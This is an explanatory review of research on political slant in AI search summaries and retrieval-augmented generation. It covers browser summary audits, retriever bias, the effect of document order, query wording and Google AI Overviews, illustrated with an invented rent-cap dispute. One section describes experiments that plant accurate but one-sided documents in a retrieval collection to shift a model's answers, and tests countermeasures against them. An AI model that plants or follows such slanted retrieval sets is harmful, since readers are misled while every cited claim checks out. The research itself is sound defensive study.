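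Language models may also label too many texts centrist. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models sort 12,000 news articles, a third from each political category. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the existing labels 48% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and all the commercial models overused "center". The labels may cause some of the mismatch because, as Park and Kim point out, they describe the outlet rather than the individual article. But if GPT-5.2 is especially likely to label short, flat prose centrist, the audit exaggerates how much slant the browsers removed. A larger check by human raters from both parties would help settle this.

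### The sentences that the article does not support

In an average browser summary, 2.5% of the sentences contradict the article, and another 14.7% contain a claim that the article neither supports nor contradicts. The second figure matters for neutrality because a summary that goes beyond its source might be adding arguments from the model's memory.

Xia and colleagues examined the 144 unverifiable sentences in their sample of 880.

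| What went wrong | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The summary credited a claim to the wrong person or group | 40 | One activist's details about planned immigration raids became the expectation of activists and officials together |
| It stated more than the article did | 37 | The article implied a motive for removing certain books, and the summary spelled it out |
| It used imprecise words | 21 | "Russian minorities" became "Russian-speaking minorities" |
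| It used other text on the web page | 19 | A place name came from the title of an embedded video |
| It added accurate background | 19 | The summary explained that two stock indexes are Indian |
| It made something up | 8 | Trump withheld details "due to security concerns", a reason the article never gave |

Added background was rare, making up about 2% of all sentences in the sample, and the published example is harmless. The browsers generally did not add the other side of the story from model memory, so a reader of the landlords' statement should not expect the summary to include the tenants' case.

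The researchers describe most of the errors as relatively minor, which seems fair for the general accuracy of news summaries. They estimate that fewer than 1% of all sentences contain pure invention. But the nine inventions they found (eight unverifiable and one that contradicted its article) were each in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained an invention.

Misattribution deserves more concern in a political dispute. It was the most common fault among the unverifiable sentences and accounted for 11 of the 19 sentences that contradicted their article. It often happens when a summariser merges two statements to save space, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" become "A and B said X and Y". Suppose the *Courier* quoted a landlord who predicts that builders will leave Eastmere and a council official who expects some delay to repairs. A merged sentence could report that landlords and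 the council both expect builders to leave. The prediction is in the article and the wording is calm, but the summary wrongly shows the council agreeing with the landlords.

### An earlier measure: the polarisation index

Before the browser audit, research had pointed to a consistent lean. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four language models summarised each article three times: once with no political instruction, once from a Democratic viewpoint and once from a Republican one. The aim was to see which partisan version the default summary resembled more.

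They measured resemblance with classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts into groups. One classifier tried to tell default summaries from Democratic ones, and another tried to tell default summaries from Republican ones. If two sets of texts are indistinguishable, a classifier can only guess and will be right 50% of the time. The easier they are to tell apart, the closer its accuracy gets to 100%. The polarisation index, P, is the difference between the two accuracies:

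P = accuracy (Democratic vs default) − accuracy (Republican vs default)

If the first classifier is right 55% of the time and the second 60%, P is −5 percentage points. In this example, the default summaries are harder to tell from the Democratic versions than from the Republican ones, so a negative P indicates a Democratic lean and a positive P indicates a Republican lean.

| Model | Average P over five topics | Furthest from zero |
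|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −4.86 | −6.14 (healthcare) |
| PaLM-2 | −3.95 | −9.49 (guns) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.46 | −3.51 (abortion) |
| Vicuna-7B | −0.04 | +1.33 (guns) |

Three of the four models leaned Democratic on every topic, and the fourth, Vicuna, was close to neutral. The average over all models and topics was −2.83, a small but fairly consistent Democratic lean.

The index does not compare summaries with their articles, which is a serious gap. Vijay and colleagues give the example of a report about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico. The default summary called for stricter gun laws in almost the same words as the Democratic version. That summary was faithful if the article made the same argument, but if the article only reported the calls, the model added a political demand. The summary would move the index towards the Democrats in either case. The index could also be negative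 because the instruction to write as a Republican changed the models' style more than the instruction to write as a Democrat did.

Zhou and Tan, in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, avoided the first problem by swapping the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in the same article and comparing the summaries. The rest of the article was identical, so any consistent difference had to come from the summariser. They found several, including less emphasis on Trump. The method works well for politicians, but it has no obvious equivalent for a dispute about rent.

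The 2024 finding that default summaries lean and the 2026 audit's finding that summaries reduce slant can both be right, partly because the studies tested different models. Vijay and colleagues left out larger systems such as GPT-4 because of the number of summaries they needed, and three of their four models were small even for the time. Newer commercial models seem to tend towards the centre. When Kennedy and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write slanted summaries, the model that rated them classified only 61% of the intended right-leaning summaries as right-leaning, compared with 85% of the intended left-leaning ones as left-leaning. Across the systems they tested, most summaries that missed the intended slant were rated centrist.

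The two studies also differ in that Xia and colleagues measured how much the slant changed from article to summary, while Vijay and colleagues measured the slant of the summary itself. A summary of a strongly Democratic article can be milder than the article and still closer to a Democratic version than to a Republican one.

Both findings hold for Edge. Of the articles in the audit, 2,919 leaned left and 2,477 leaned right, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. Of Edge's summaries of the same articles, 2,182 leaned left and 1,292 leaned right, or about 1.7 to 1. Fewer summaries than articles leaned in either direction, but a larger share of those that did leaned left. In Chrome and Comet, the ratio fell slightly, to about 1.1 to 1.

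### When one source is enough

A single-source summary is the right choice when the question is about the document. A tenant who wants to know whether the Eastmere cap covers a twelve-year-old building needs only the council's text, and four more pages would add opportunities for error. Similarly, a journalist who wants the landlords' association's own case needs only its statement. For that purpose, a summariser that tones the statement down, as Edge often did with right-leaning articles, is less useful than one that doesn't.

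Summarising a single source can also be the right choice when that source already compares others. A faithful summary of the university review would include both of its findings and would probably describe the evidence better than a summary of several campaign pages, though it would not cover Eastmere's own rule.

Single-source summaries are also easier to check, because everything in them should appear in one source. Readers with little time can start by checking who said what, because the browsers often got that wrong. Calm wording in a summary does not show that the article was balanced.

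The method fails when a reader wants to settle the dispute. A resident who asks whether the rent cap is a good idea, with only the landlords' statement open, needs at least one more document.

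## Why adding search results should reduce bias, and when it cannot

A second document helps the Eastmere resident only if it leans differently from the first. After the landlords' statement, the tenants' union post would give the resident the other side of the dispute, but a letting agent's blog may just repeat the landlords' side. A search-based summary is supposed to do this extra reading for the user, and there are three main reasons to expect less bias from it.

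| Reason to expect less bias | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Several sources offset one another | They lean in different directions, and the model uses all of them |
| Retrieved text displaces the slant in model memory | The model follows the documents, and they are less slanted than its memory |
| Citations let readers check the summary | Readers open the links, the linked pages support the claims, and readers can tell what is missing |

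### The averaging argument

Suppose a slant score runs from −1 (entirely for the tenants) to +1 (entirely for the landlords), and a fair account of the rent cap scores 0. A source's error, meaning its distance from 0, has two parts. One is a bias that all the sources share, b. Every publisher in Eastmere might depend on property advertising, for example. The other part differs from source to source, and its typical size (its standard deviation) is s. If these individual errors are independent and average zero, a summary that gives n sources equal weight has an expected squared error of

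b² + s²/n

The second term shrinks as n grows because independent errors partly cancel. The first term stays the same because every source adds the same b. With b = 0.2 and s = 0.4, the result is:

| Sources (n) | Shared part (b²) | Individual part (s²/n) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
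| No limit | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few sources. Going from one source to four cuts the error by 0.12, but the next twelve cut it by only 0.03. The error never falls below 0.04, however many sources are added.

Web pages are often not independent, because local sites reprint agency stories and press releases. If two of the four sources are copies of the same text, the expected squared error is 0.10 instead of 0.08. Dropping one of them and averaging the remaining three gives about 0.093, so including the duplicate makes the summary slightly worse.

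Using a second search engine probably adds little independence either, because its results tend to lean the same way as the first's. In *Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLMs and Web Search Engines*, Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues (2026) sent 544 opinion questions to Google and Bing and collected up to 100 pages per question from each. A language model then classified each page as supporting, opposing or neutral. The average stance for each question correlated at 0.85 between the two engines on one set of questions and 0.81 on the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

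Using the formula also requires already knowing the fair position. The fair position on whether the cap will reduce the number of homes for rent depends on the research. If a landlord predicts collapse and a union predicts no effect, the evidence would support the midpoint between their predictions only by luck.

### How one document's slant reaches the answer

Averaging helps only if the model passes on what its sources contain. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how much of a document's slant reaches the answer. They wrote 200 test questions on US political controversies, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. In one, the liberal answer was that a higher minimum wage would raise living standards for low earners, and the conservative answer was that it would destroy jobs. Scores ran from −1 for always choosing the liberal answer to +1 for always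 choosing the conservative one. A parallel test asked for famous people in various fields and recorded whether the models named men or women.

For each question, the system retrieved one document. The researchers changed the slant of these documents by retraining the embedder, a small model that finds texts close in meaning to a query. They made 120 versions and combined 40 of them with each of six language models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. In all six, a straight line described the results well:

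slant of the answers = sensitivity × slant of the documents + the model's own slant + a remainder

Sensitivity is the share of a change in the documents' bias that appears in the answers. At a sensitivity of 0.6, documents that are 0.5 more conservative make the answers 0.3 more conservative. The models were less sensitive on politics than on famous men and women, and their sensitivity to political documents varied a good deal.

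Without any documents, the biggest Llama model scored −0.81, a strong liberal lean. With retrieved documents, its score reached zero when they leaned only +0.04, so an evenly balanced set would have made it almost neutral. The smallest Llama reached zero only when the documents leaned +0.40, and Mistral only when they leaned +0.53.

Kim and colleagues recommend biasing the retriever in the opposite direction to the model, because a system with a neutral retriever is often still biased. The right amount of bias differs between models, so developers have to find it with trial questions. Some other models were so strongly biased, and responded so little to changes in the retriever, that no retriever could balance their answers.

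### Several documents in order

Search systems usually give the model more than one page. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the formula by giving each position in the list of documents its own weight:

R = L + w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ

R is the slant of the answers, L is the model's own slant, E₁ is the slant of the first document, w₁ is the weight of the first position, and so on for k documents. The formula assumes that the documents' effects add up and that no document changes the effect of another.

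An invented example shows how much the order of the sources can matter. Suppose the model's own slant is −0.05, slightly towards the tenants, and the three positions have weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15. The landlords' statement scores +0.6, the tenants' union post −0.5 and the university review −0.1, so their unweighted average slant is zero.

| Documents, in order | Calculation | Slant of the answer |
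|---|---|---|
| Landlords, union, review | −0.05 + 0.240 − 0.125 − 0.015 | +0.05 |
| Union, review, landlords | −0.05 − 0.200 − 0.025 + 0.090 | −0.185 |
| Three pages for landlords (+0.6, +0.5, +0.7) | −0.05 + 0.240 + 0.125 + 0.105 | +0.42 |
| Landlords' statement alone, with all the weight (0.80) | −0.05 + 0.480 | +0.43 |

The same three pages produce a nearly neutral answer in one order and a clear lean towards the tenants in another. Three pages that all favour the landlords give +0.42, hardly better than the +0.43 from the landlords' statement alone. A reader who saw three sources cited might reasonably expect more balance.

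To estimate the actual weight models give each document position, Zhao and colleagues kept liberal and conservative statements in separate collections and controlled the probability that each position received one or the other. They tried 36 combinations of these probabilities for two documents, 64 for three and 243 for five. Four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) answered 200 political questions and 220 questions about notable men and women. On politics, Llama and Gemma gave the most weight to the first documents, Mistral favored both early and late ones, and Qwen spread its weight more evenly. The influence of any single position fell as the number of documents grew.

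The researchers then tested the formula on combinations they had left out when fitting it. For political questions, it explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in slant. It did worst when Gemma used five documents to answer questions about men and women, where it explained 40%, possibly because Gemma refused so many of those questions. Zhao and colleagues report that the formula predicts slant in 17 of 24 settings (four models, two kinds of bias and three numbers of documents), but they do not define what counts as a successful prediction.

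These results probably overstate how closely a written summary follows its sources. The models had to choose A or B "based on the context", with no option to describe both sides. They were also far smaller than the models behind current search products. A sum of separate effects also cannot represent how one source affects the weight another deserves. For example, if the university review contradicts the union's claim about supply, a careful model should give that claim less weight.

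Both formulas also average over many questions, so a system that favoured landlords on half of them and tenants on the other half would score zero, although every answer was slanted. The scores therefore measure the shared bias b and largely miss the individual errors s. This may be why extra documents made so little difference in Zhao and colleagues' ordinary retrieval tests, where Llama scored −0.30 with one document and −0.25 with five, and Qwen went from −0.32 to −0.42. Someone who asks a single question could still benefit from the extra sources.

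### When retrieval displaces model memory

The same experiments offer some of the clearest evidence that documents can displace a model's own slant. The political collection was balanced, and the retriever leaned only slightly liberal (−0.12). At first sight, retrieval helped Llama and Qwen but made Gemma and Mistral more slanted. Gemma and Mistral had refused most questions when they had no documents, however, and each refusal counted as zero. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives a fairer comparison:

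| Model | Refused, no documents | Slant of answers, no documents | Refused, three documents | Slant of answers, three documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0% | −0.72 | 0% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 89% | −0.91 | 26.5% | −0.24 |
| Mistral | 65.5% | −0.65 | 3% | −0.37 |
| Qwen | 0% | −0.80 | 0% | −0.47 |

On this measure, retrieval made all four models' answers less slanted. Gemma's figure without documents is uncertain because the model answered only about 22 questions. None of the models became neutral, and part of the remaining slant came from the retriever.

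The result was the opposite for questions about notable people. The collection itself favoured men, and the retriever favoured them even more, so Llama went from choosing the man 54% of the time without documents to 90% with one retrieved document.

Retrieved text can also displace a correct answer. Two studies of COVID-19 treatments examined how far models take on the ideology of the texts they retrieve. Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 academic articles for *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed accepted scientific standards. The researchers identified three dimensions of ideology by analysing which words tended to occur together. Articles at one end of the main dimension endorsed disputed drugs, while those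 at the other discussed the pandemic's effect on mental health.

Four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B) answered questions with and without these texts. The researchers scored how similar the answers were to the articles at each end, with 1 as the maximum. Retrieval raised the average similarity in meaning at five of the six ends and left it unchanged at the sixth. For the articles endorsing disputed drugs, the average rose from 0.80 to 0.87.

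A follow-up study, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026), varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Similarity was higher with retrieval at all five temperatures tested. Telling GPT-4o mini to stay strictly neutral reduced the similarity but did not eliminate it.

These scores are weak evidence that the models adopted a viewpoint. The standard retrieval prompt told them to use only the retrieved text, and any answer that follows its source will resemble it. A sentence reporting that some doctors recommended hydroxychloroquine shares much of its vocabulary with a sentence recommending it. According to the follow-up, human judges may be needed to confirm the results. Still, if a search returned only articles promoting hydroxychloroquine, a model that followed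 them closely would give a worse answer than Gemini did from memory, when it said that rigorous trials had shown no significant benefit from the drug.

Displacement is also incomplete, because models add material that their documents do not contain. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer one question about each of 21,727 US political news articles, using only the article. The share of sentences that the article did not support ranged from 7.8% for GPT-4o mini to 21.3% for DeepSeek 7B. A classifier labelled 67.5% of the unsupported sentences as left-leaning for left- and right-leaning articles combined, and 63.2% for right-leaning articles alone.

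This suggests that a model's own slant returns in sentences the source does not support. But the classifier learned from whole articles and had to label every sentence left or right, even those with no political content. It scored only 0.74 out of 1 on a test set of articles, and Wang and colleagues cannot rule out that it errs more often in one direction. "Unsupported" sentences also include more than material from the model's memory. In the audit of three browsers, the most common fault among unverifiable sentences was crediting a claim to the wrong person.

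### Choosing documents to cancel a model's slant

If the slant of the answers depends on the slant and order of the documents, a developer can choose documents that offset the model. Zhao and colleagues built a method called FARO to do this. It starts with the 20 most relevant documents for each question and labels each one −1 (liberal) or +1 (conservative). It then looks for the selection and order with the highest value of

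total relevance − λR²

R is the predicted slant over the whole set of questions, and λ sets how heavily slant counts against relevance. Because R depends on every question, solving the problem directly is slow for large sets. FARO instead gives slant a fixed weight, so it can find the best arrangement for each question separately. It repeats this with 81 different weights and keeps the most relevant set of arrangements whose predicted slant is within 0.1 of zero.

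The researchers then ran the models with the chosen documents. With three documents, Llama's slant on political questions went from −0.24 to −0.06 with almost no loss of relevance. Qwen's went from −0.47 to +0.05, but relevance fell to 0.81, on a scale where the three most relevant of the 20 documents score 1 and the three least relevant score 0. Gemma's slant barely changed. The measured slant was within the 0.1 target in 17 of the 24 settings, which may explain the figure of 17 successful predictions.

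The method is less suitable for a single summary. It balances the total over a set of questions, so the answer about Eastmere could still favour one side. It has no label for a page that takes no side, such as the council's. It may also offset a model's liberal bias with mostly conservative sources, and a reader who checked the citations would then have good reason to suspect a conservative bias.

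### Newer models and written answers

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, studied newer and mostly larger models that wrote free-form answers. They used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics with no generally accepted answer. Each model wrote three to five sentences based on five retrieved documents. The researchers added accurate but one-sided documents to the collection, all for the proposal in one version and all against it in another. GPT-5 mini labelled each answer as for, neutral or against. The score is the share of answers for the proposal minus the share against.

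Claude Opus 4.8 shifted further as the share of added documents grew:

| Added documents as a share of those arguing about the topic | Score when they argue for | Score when they argue against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The shares are measured across the whole collection, and the added documents may have made up a larger share of the five documents that the model read. Four other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, moved in the same directions at the highest share. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that sources supported the claims in all 252. Fact-checking each sentence would therefore not have exposed the problem.

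Yang and colleagues then changed which five documents the model received. A small classifier picked two documents for the proposal, two against and one neutral. They also tried an instruction that warned the model of possible imbalance and told it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. At the highest share of added documents, the scores were:

| | Added documents argue for | Added documents argue against |
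|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Balanced documents reduced bias much more than the instruction did, which strongly supports the idea that opposing sources offset one another. An instruction cannot supply an argument that the retrieved pages lack. The fixed quota of two documents from each side suits these questions because none has an accepted answer. On a question that research has largely settled, the same quota would create false balance.

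Like the earlier experiments, the study controlled what the search could find, so it cannot show how often ordinary searches produce such one-sided sets. Measuring that requires audits of the sources that real products cite.

### What web pages add to a model's reasons

Retrieval can also widen the kinds of reasons a summary gives. Chowdhury and colleagues asked two small models without web search, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for a stance and a short justification on each of their 544 questions. The two models' stances correlated at about 0.75 with each other but at only 0.34 to 0.47 with those of the web pages, so a second chatbot answering from memory adds little independent opinion.

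The models gave mostly factual and logical reasons, while the web pages also appealed to moral principles, practical consequences, authority and emotion. On the rent cap, a model working from memory would probably discuss supply and prices. The tenants' union post would also mention the families who can now stay in their homes, and an owner's page might add the principle that people should control their own property. Both sides would probably find a summary incomplete without such reasons, even if it represented the economics fairly.

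The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers asked the models for a "brief natural explanation" but extracted from each web page a quotation showing the author's final position. These tasks encourage different kinds of sentence. A third language model assigned all the labels, and the tested models' stances were unstable. When the researchers reversed the meaning of a question, GPT-4.1 nano often kept supporting the proposition, in more than a third of cases in one set. Retrieval also helps only if the moral and personal reasons remain in the summary.

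### What citations can check

Citations let readers check individual claims and see part of the mix of sources. If all three links under an Eastmere summary lead to landlords' groups, readers can see that the summary may be one-sided, even if the text doesn't say so.

Citations are useful for checking only if the system finds suitable pages. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that GPT models became much better at political fact-checking with web search and often cited PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, or other credible sources. Gemini models struggled to use search and rarely cited anything relevant. Both families have changed since then, but the result shows that search alone does not guarantee useful citations. The most dependable results came from systems that retrieved from a carefully chosen collection, but their neutrality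 then depends on whoever chooses the collection.

Even perfect citations would not show readers that a collection of sources is one-sided, like the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment. To find that out, readers would have to search for the opposing case themselves, and the summary was supposed to save them that work.

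## Wording the search query

Finding the opposing case requires a search query, and the query's wording can favour one side. A resident who types "dangers of the Eastmere rent freeze" uses the landlords' name for the rule and asks only about its faults. A neighbour who types "benefits of Eastmere rent protection" uses the tenants' name and asks only about its advantages. Because search engines rank pages largely by how well they match the query, the two will probably see different evidence.

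Search systems match pages to a query in two main ways. Keyword retrievers count the words that the query and a page share, and give rare words more weight. Dense retrievers convert the query and each page into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then return the pages whose lists are closest to the query's.

A simplified keyword search shows the effect. Suppose a system ignores small words such as "of" and gives each page one point for every other word of the query that it contains:

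| Page | "dangers of the Eastmere rent freeze for repairs" | "benefits of Eastmere rent protection for families" |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords' statement | 4 (Eastmere, rent, freeze, repairs) | 2 (Eastmere, rent) |
| Tenants' union post | 2 (Eastmere, rent) | 4 (Eastmere, rent, protection, families) |
| Council's page | 2 | 2 |
| *Courier* report | 2 | 2 |
| University review | 1 (rent) | 1 (rent) |

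Each query ranks one campaign's page first. The university review has the best evidence on rent caps but ranks last both times, because it predates the vote and never mentions Eastmere. A dense retriever might rank the review higher, since it can match "dangers" with "drawbacks". But because it matches by meaning, it can also favor pages that share the query's attitude.

### How far a lean in the wording shifts the results

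Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested five dense retrievers and one keyword retriever on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each pair about the same aspect of the same story, with one query leaning left and the other right. On a plan to raise the US minimum wage to $10.10, one query asked whether it was "a fair way to reduce inequality" and the other whether it would "unfairly distribute job losses".

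The researchers scored the top ten results for each query by subtracting the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by ten. All six retrievers favoured articles from the asker's side. The average gap between the scores of the two queries in a pair ranged from 0.023 to 0.045, where 2 would mean each query retrieved only its own side's articles. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes a score by 0.2, so the average gap equals one such replacement in every four to nine pairs of searches.

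That shift is small, but it is probably larger in practice, because the experiment made left-leaning and right-leaning people ask about the same aspect of an issue. If they chose their own questions, a left-leaning person might ask about the fairness of a minimum wage and a right-leaning person about its cost to employers.

Removing loaded words from a query may not remove its lean. When Tang and colleagues adjusted for how typical each query's vocabulary was of the left or right, gaps of 0.018 to 0.038 remained. In a test with 2,552 real questions from Reddit, every retriever again favoured the asker's side, though vocabulary could account for most of the gap in two of the dense retrievers.

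Wording can also affect the quality of the results. In a second test, the researchers added features of African American Language to 4,999 health questions, and all six retrievers ranked the doctor's answer lower. Translating the questions back into mainstream English before searching did not eliminate this drop in ranking.

Much larger shifts appear when a query includes a politician's name. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2026) searched for 57 debate topics, such as abortion and book bans, in three ways: the topic alone, "Biden on" the topic and "Trump on" the topic. They ran the queries on Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News within ten hours in late September 2024 and used GPT-4 to sort the headlines by framing.

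| Main emphasis of the headline | Topic alone | "Biden on…" | "Trump on…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue itself | 58.2% | 39.4% | 35.7% |
| Conflict or political strategy | 25.6% | 43.2% | 48.7% |

A summary written from the second or third set of headlines would probably cover the fight more and the policy less. However, a partisan word in the query doesn't reliably retrieve sources from that party's side. On all three engines, "Trump" queries drew more left-leaning outlets than the other two versions did. Poudel and Weninger suggest that the engines may be compensating for the query, or that outlets write more about politicians they oppose.

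The study provides less evidence about slanted wording than its labels imply. "Trump on abortion" is a query about Trump, so the campaign news that the search engine returned six weeks before an election was relevant. The framing categories are also hard to apply, since human coders agreed only modestly with one another.

### Queries that follow from beliefs

People often put their beliefs into a query without intending to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first, 768 people gave their opinions on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then wrote a search term for each. The share of terms that leaned in one direction ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effect of the coronavirus. The direction of the terms tended to match the writer's beliefs,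 but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

The link was stronger, at 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they already believed.

To test whether such wording matters, the researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term. On a seven-point scale of how healthy caffeine is, people who searched for its risks averaged 3.51, those who searched for its benefits 5.06, and those who searched for both 4.43. In a check with 251 other people, beliefs did not differ when everyone saw the same results page under different search terms, so the pages had changed people's beliefs, not the wording alone.

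The effect could carry over into behaviour. In a laboratory study of 346 Dutch students, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

Leung and Urminsky also showed 774 people ChatGPT 3.5's response to one of two opposite queries. The responses acknowledged the other side, but people's beliefs still moved towards the query. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of participants' answers. For nuclear energy it was 0.50, well below the 1.39 they had found with Google. For gas prices it was almost the same as with Google (0.53 against 0.54), and for crime rates it was larger (0.53 against 0.29). ChatGPT 3.5 answered from its training data, without a search engine, so these results show that a model's own answers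 can lean in the direction of the query.

Most of the later experiments were about caffeine, a topic on which people change their minds easily. The researchers expect smaller effects on polarised political topics, where people resist evidence against their side.

### When the model rewrites the question

In a grounded summary, the user's wording may never reach the search engine, because the model usually writes its own queries. Rewriting can remove the user's framing, but it can also preserve or even strengthen it. A model that receives "Why will the rent cap hurt Eastmere?" could do any of the following:

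| Approach | Queries sent | Effect on the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the question | "why will rent cap hurt Eastmere" | Keeps the assumption of harm |
| Restate it neutrally | "Eastmere rent cap effects" | Removes the assumption |
| Split the claim into parts | "rent cap fewer repairs", "rent cap builders leaving", "rent control housing shortage" | Repeats the assumption three times |
| Cover both sides and the research | "rent cap harms", "rent cap benefits tenants", "rent control research" | Treats harm as one possibility |

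Splitting the claim into parts is the easiest of these to mistake for thorough research. The model runs three searches and may cite ten pages, but every search starts from the same assumption. In the averaging formula, that assumption adds to b, the bias all the sources share, and adding more sources cannot reduce b.

Leung and Urminsky found that an early AI version of Bing sometimes reworded one-sided queries neutrally, changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" and "gas prices will go up" to "gas prices prediction". It did not do this consistently, and in a test with 296 people, opposite queries about caffeine still led to different beliefs. The products have since changed, but users still seldom know whether a model has made their query neutral.

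Even after a neutral rewrite of the query, the model that writes the summary usually receives the user's own words along with the retrieved pages, so it can still return to the question's assumption of harm. In the PARETO survey, answers to charged questions got lower approval than answers to neutral ones, apparently without any search. To measure how much of a wording effect comes from retrieval, researchers need a separate test that keeps the documents the same.

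### Leading queries in Google's AI Overviews

The gap that Xu and colleagues found between full questions and other queries suggests that wording also influences whether Google shows a summary at all. An earlier Australian study by Shir Weinbrand, described in ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), examined more than 17,000 results for political and news searches between April and June 2025 and found that nearly half had an overview. Searches about political issues produced fuller summaries than searches about political news. Notices that no overview was available appeared most often for searches involving political figures or sensitive topics.

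A search for "Eastmere rent cap" might bring up a long explanation, while a search for the name of the councillor who proposed it might bring up only links. Readers can't tell from the notice whether Google lacked reliable material or chose not to write a summary.

When an overview does appear, leading words can change its content. Ramsay (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, presents research by Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam on two conspiracy theories. One is that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to control the weather. The other is that "15-minute cities", a planning idea that puts daily needs within a short walk, are a plot to monitor and confine residents. For a week in January 2026, the researchers collected Google results for ordinary queries and for queries that hinted at belief in the theory, such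 as "15 minute city segregation".

The hinting queries produced notably different overviews. Most of these rejected the theory, but often with little more than the word "misinformation". On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The aircraft theory, which is older and better known, caused far fewer problems. A Google spokesperson replied that overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". This matching explains the problem, because if mainly believers use a phrase, a search for it will tend to find their pages.

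Changing a single word in a query sometimes appears to change the style of the answer. In July 2026, many people noticed that Google answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" in a different style from the same question with "black". Google attributed the response to the websites it had drawn on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026).

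A month later, the information retrieval researcher Bhaskar Mitra reproduced an Islamophobic overview for the query "am alone with a muslim". He reported that replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" did not seem to produce the same harm (Mitra, 2026, *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*). However, Tangermann and Christian reported several cases of other users getting harmful answers about other groups (2026, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*). Google corrected the feature within days, according to Fraga (2026, *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades*).

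Mitra cautions that results almost certainly vary by place, time and user, and that Google may also pick at random among several possible answers. A pair of screenshots can therefore show that Google gave those answers, but proving that the changed word caused the difference would require repeating both queries many times under the same conditions.

In *Confirmation bias in search*, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes running into the same problem. Google answered "Is Sheffield an unsafe city?" by calling Sheffield the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, a county with only one major city. It answered "Is Sheffield a safe city?" by calling it one of the safest major cities in the UK. Stafford posted the contrast online, and people who tried the same questions replied that their answers matched his.

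Leading queries also have less effect on some topics. According to Stafford, this is partly because technology companies intervened during the COVID-19 pandemic so that leading questions about vaccine safety would return balanced information. Stafford adds that some questions, such as "Is the earth a planet?", have such clear answers that the web has hardly any material for a biased one. The protection may depend on the search engine. Brave, another search engine, answered a question about the dangers of vaccination by discussing side effects, but its answer to a question about the safety of vaccination began with "Yes".

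A local rent cap has neither kind of protection. No company is likely to have adjusted its results for Eastmere, and the merits of the cap are open to dispute. But only four pages deal with the decision itself, so a system that reads ten may find all four however the query is worded. The wording would then mostly affect their order and which pages about rent control elsewhere fill the other six places.

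### Restating the question neutrally

The easiest remedy is to remove the assumed conclusion from the question. "Why will the rent cap hurt Eastmere?" becomes "What are the effects of Eastmere's rent cap?" A person can do this before typing, and a developer can instruct the model to do it before searching. The new question should still name the city and the rule, or the search may return pages about rent control anywhere.

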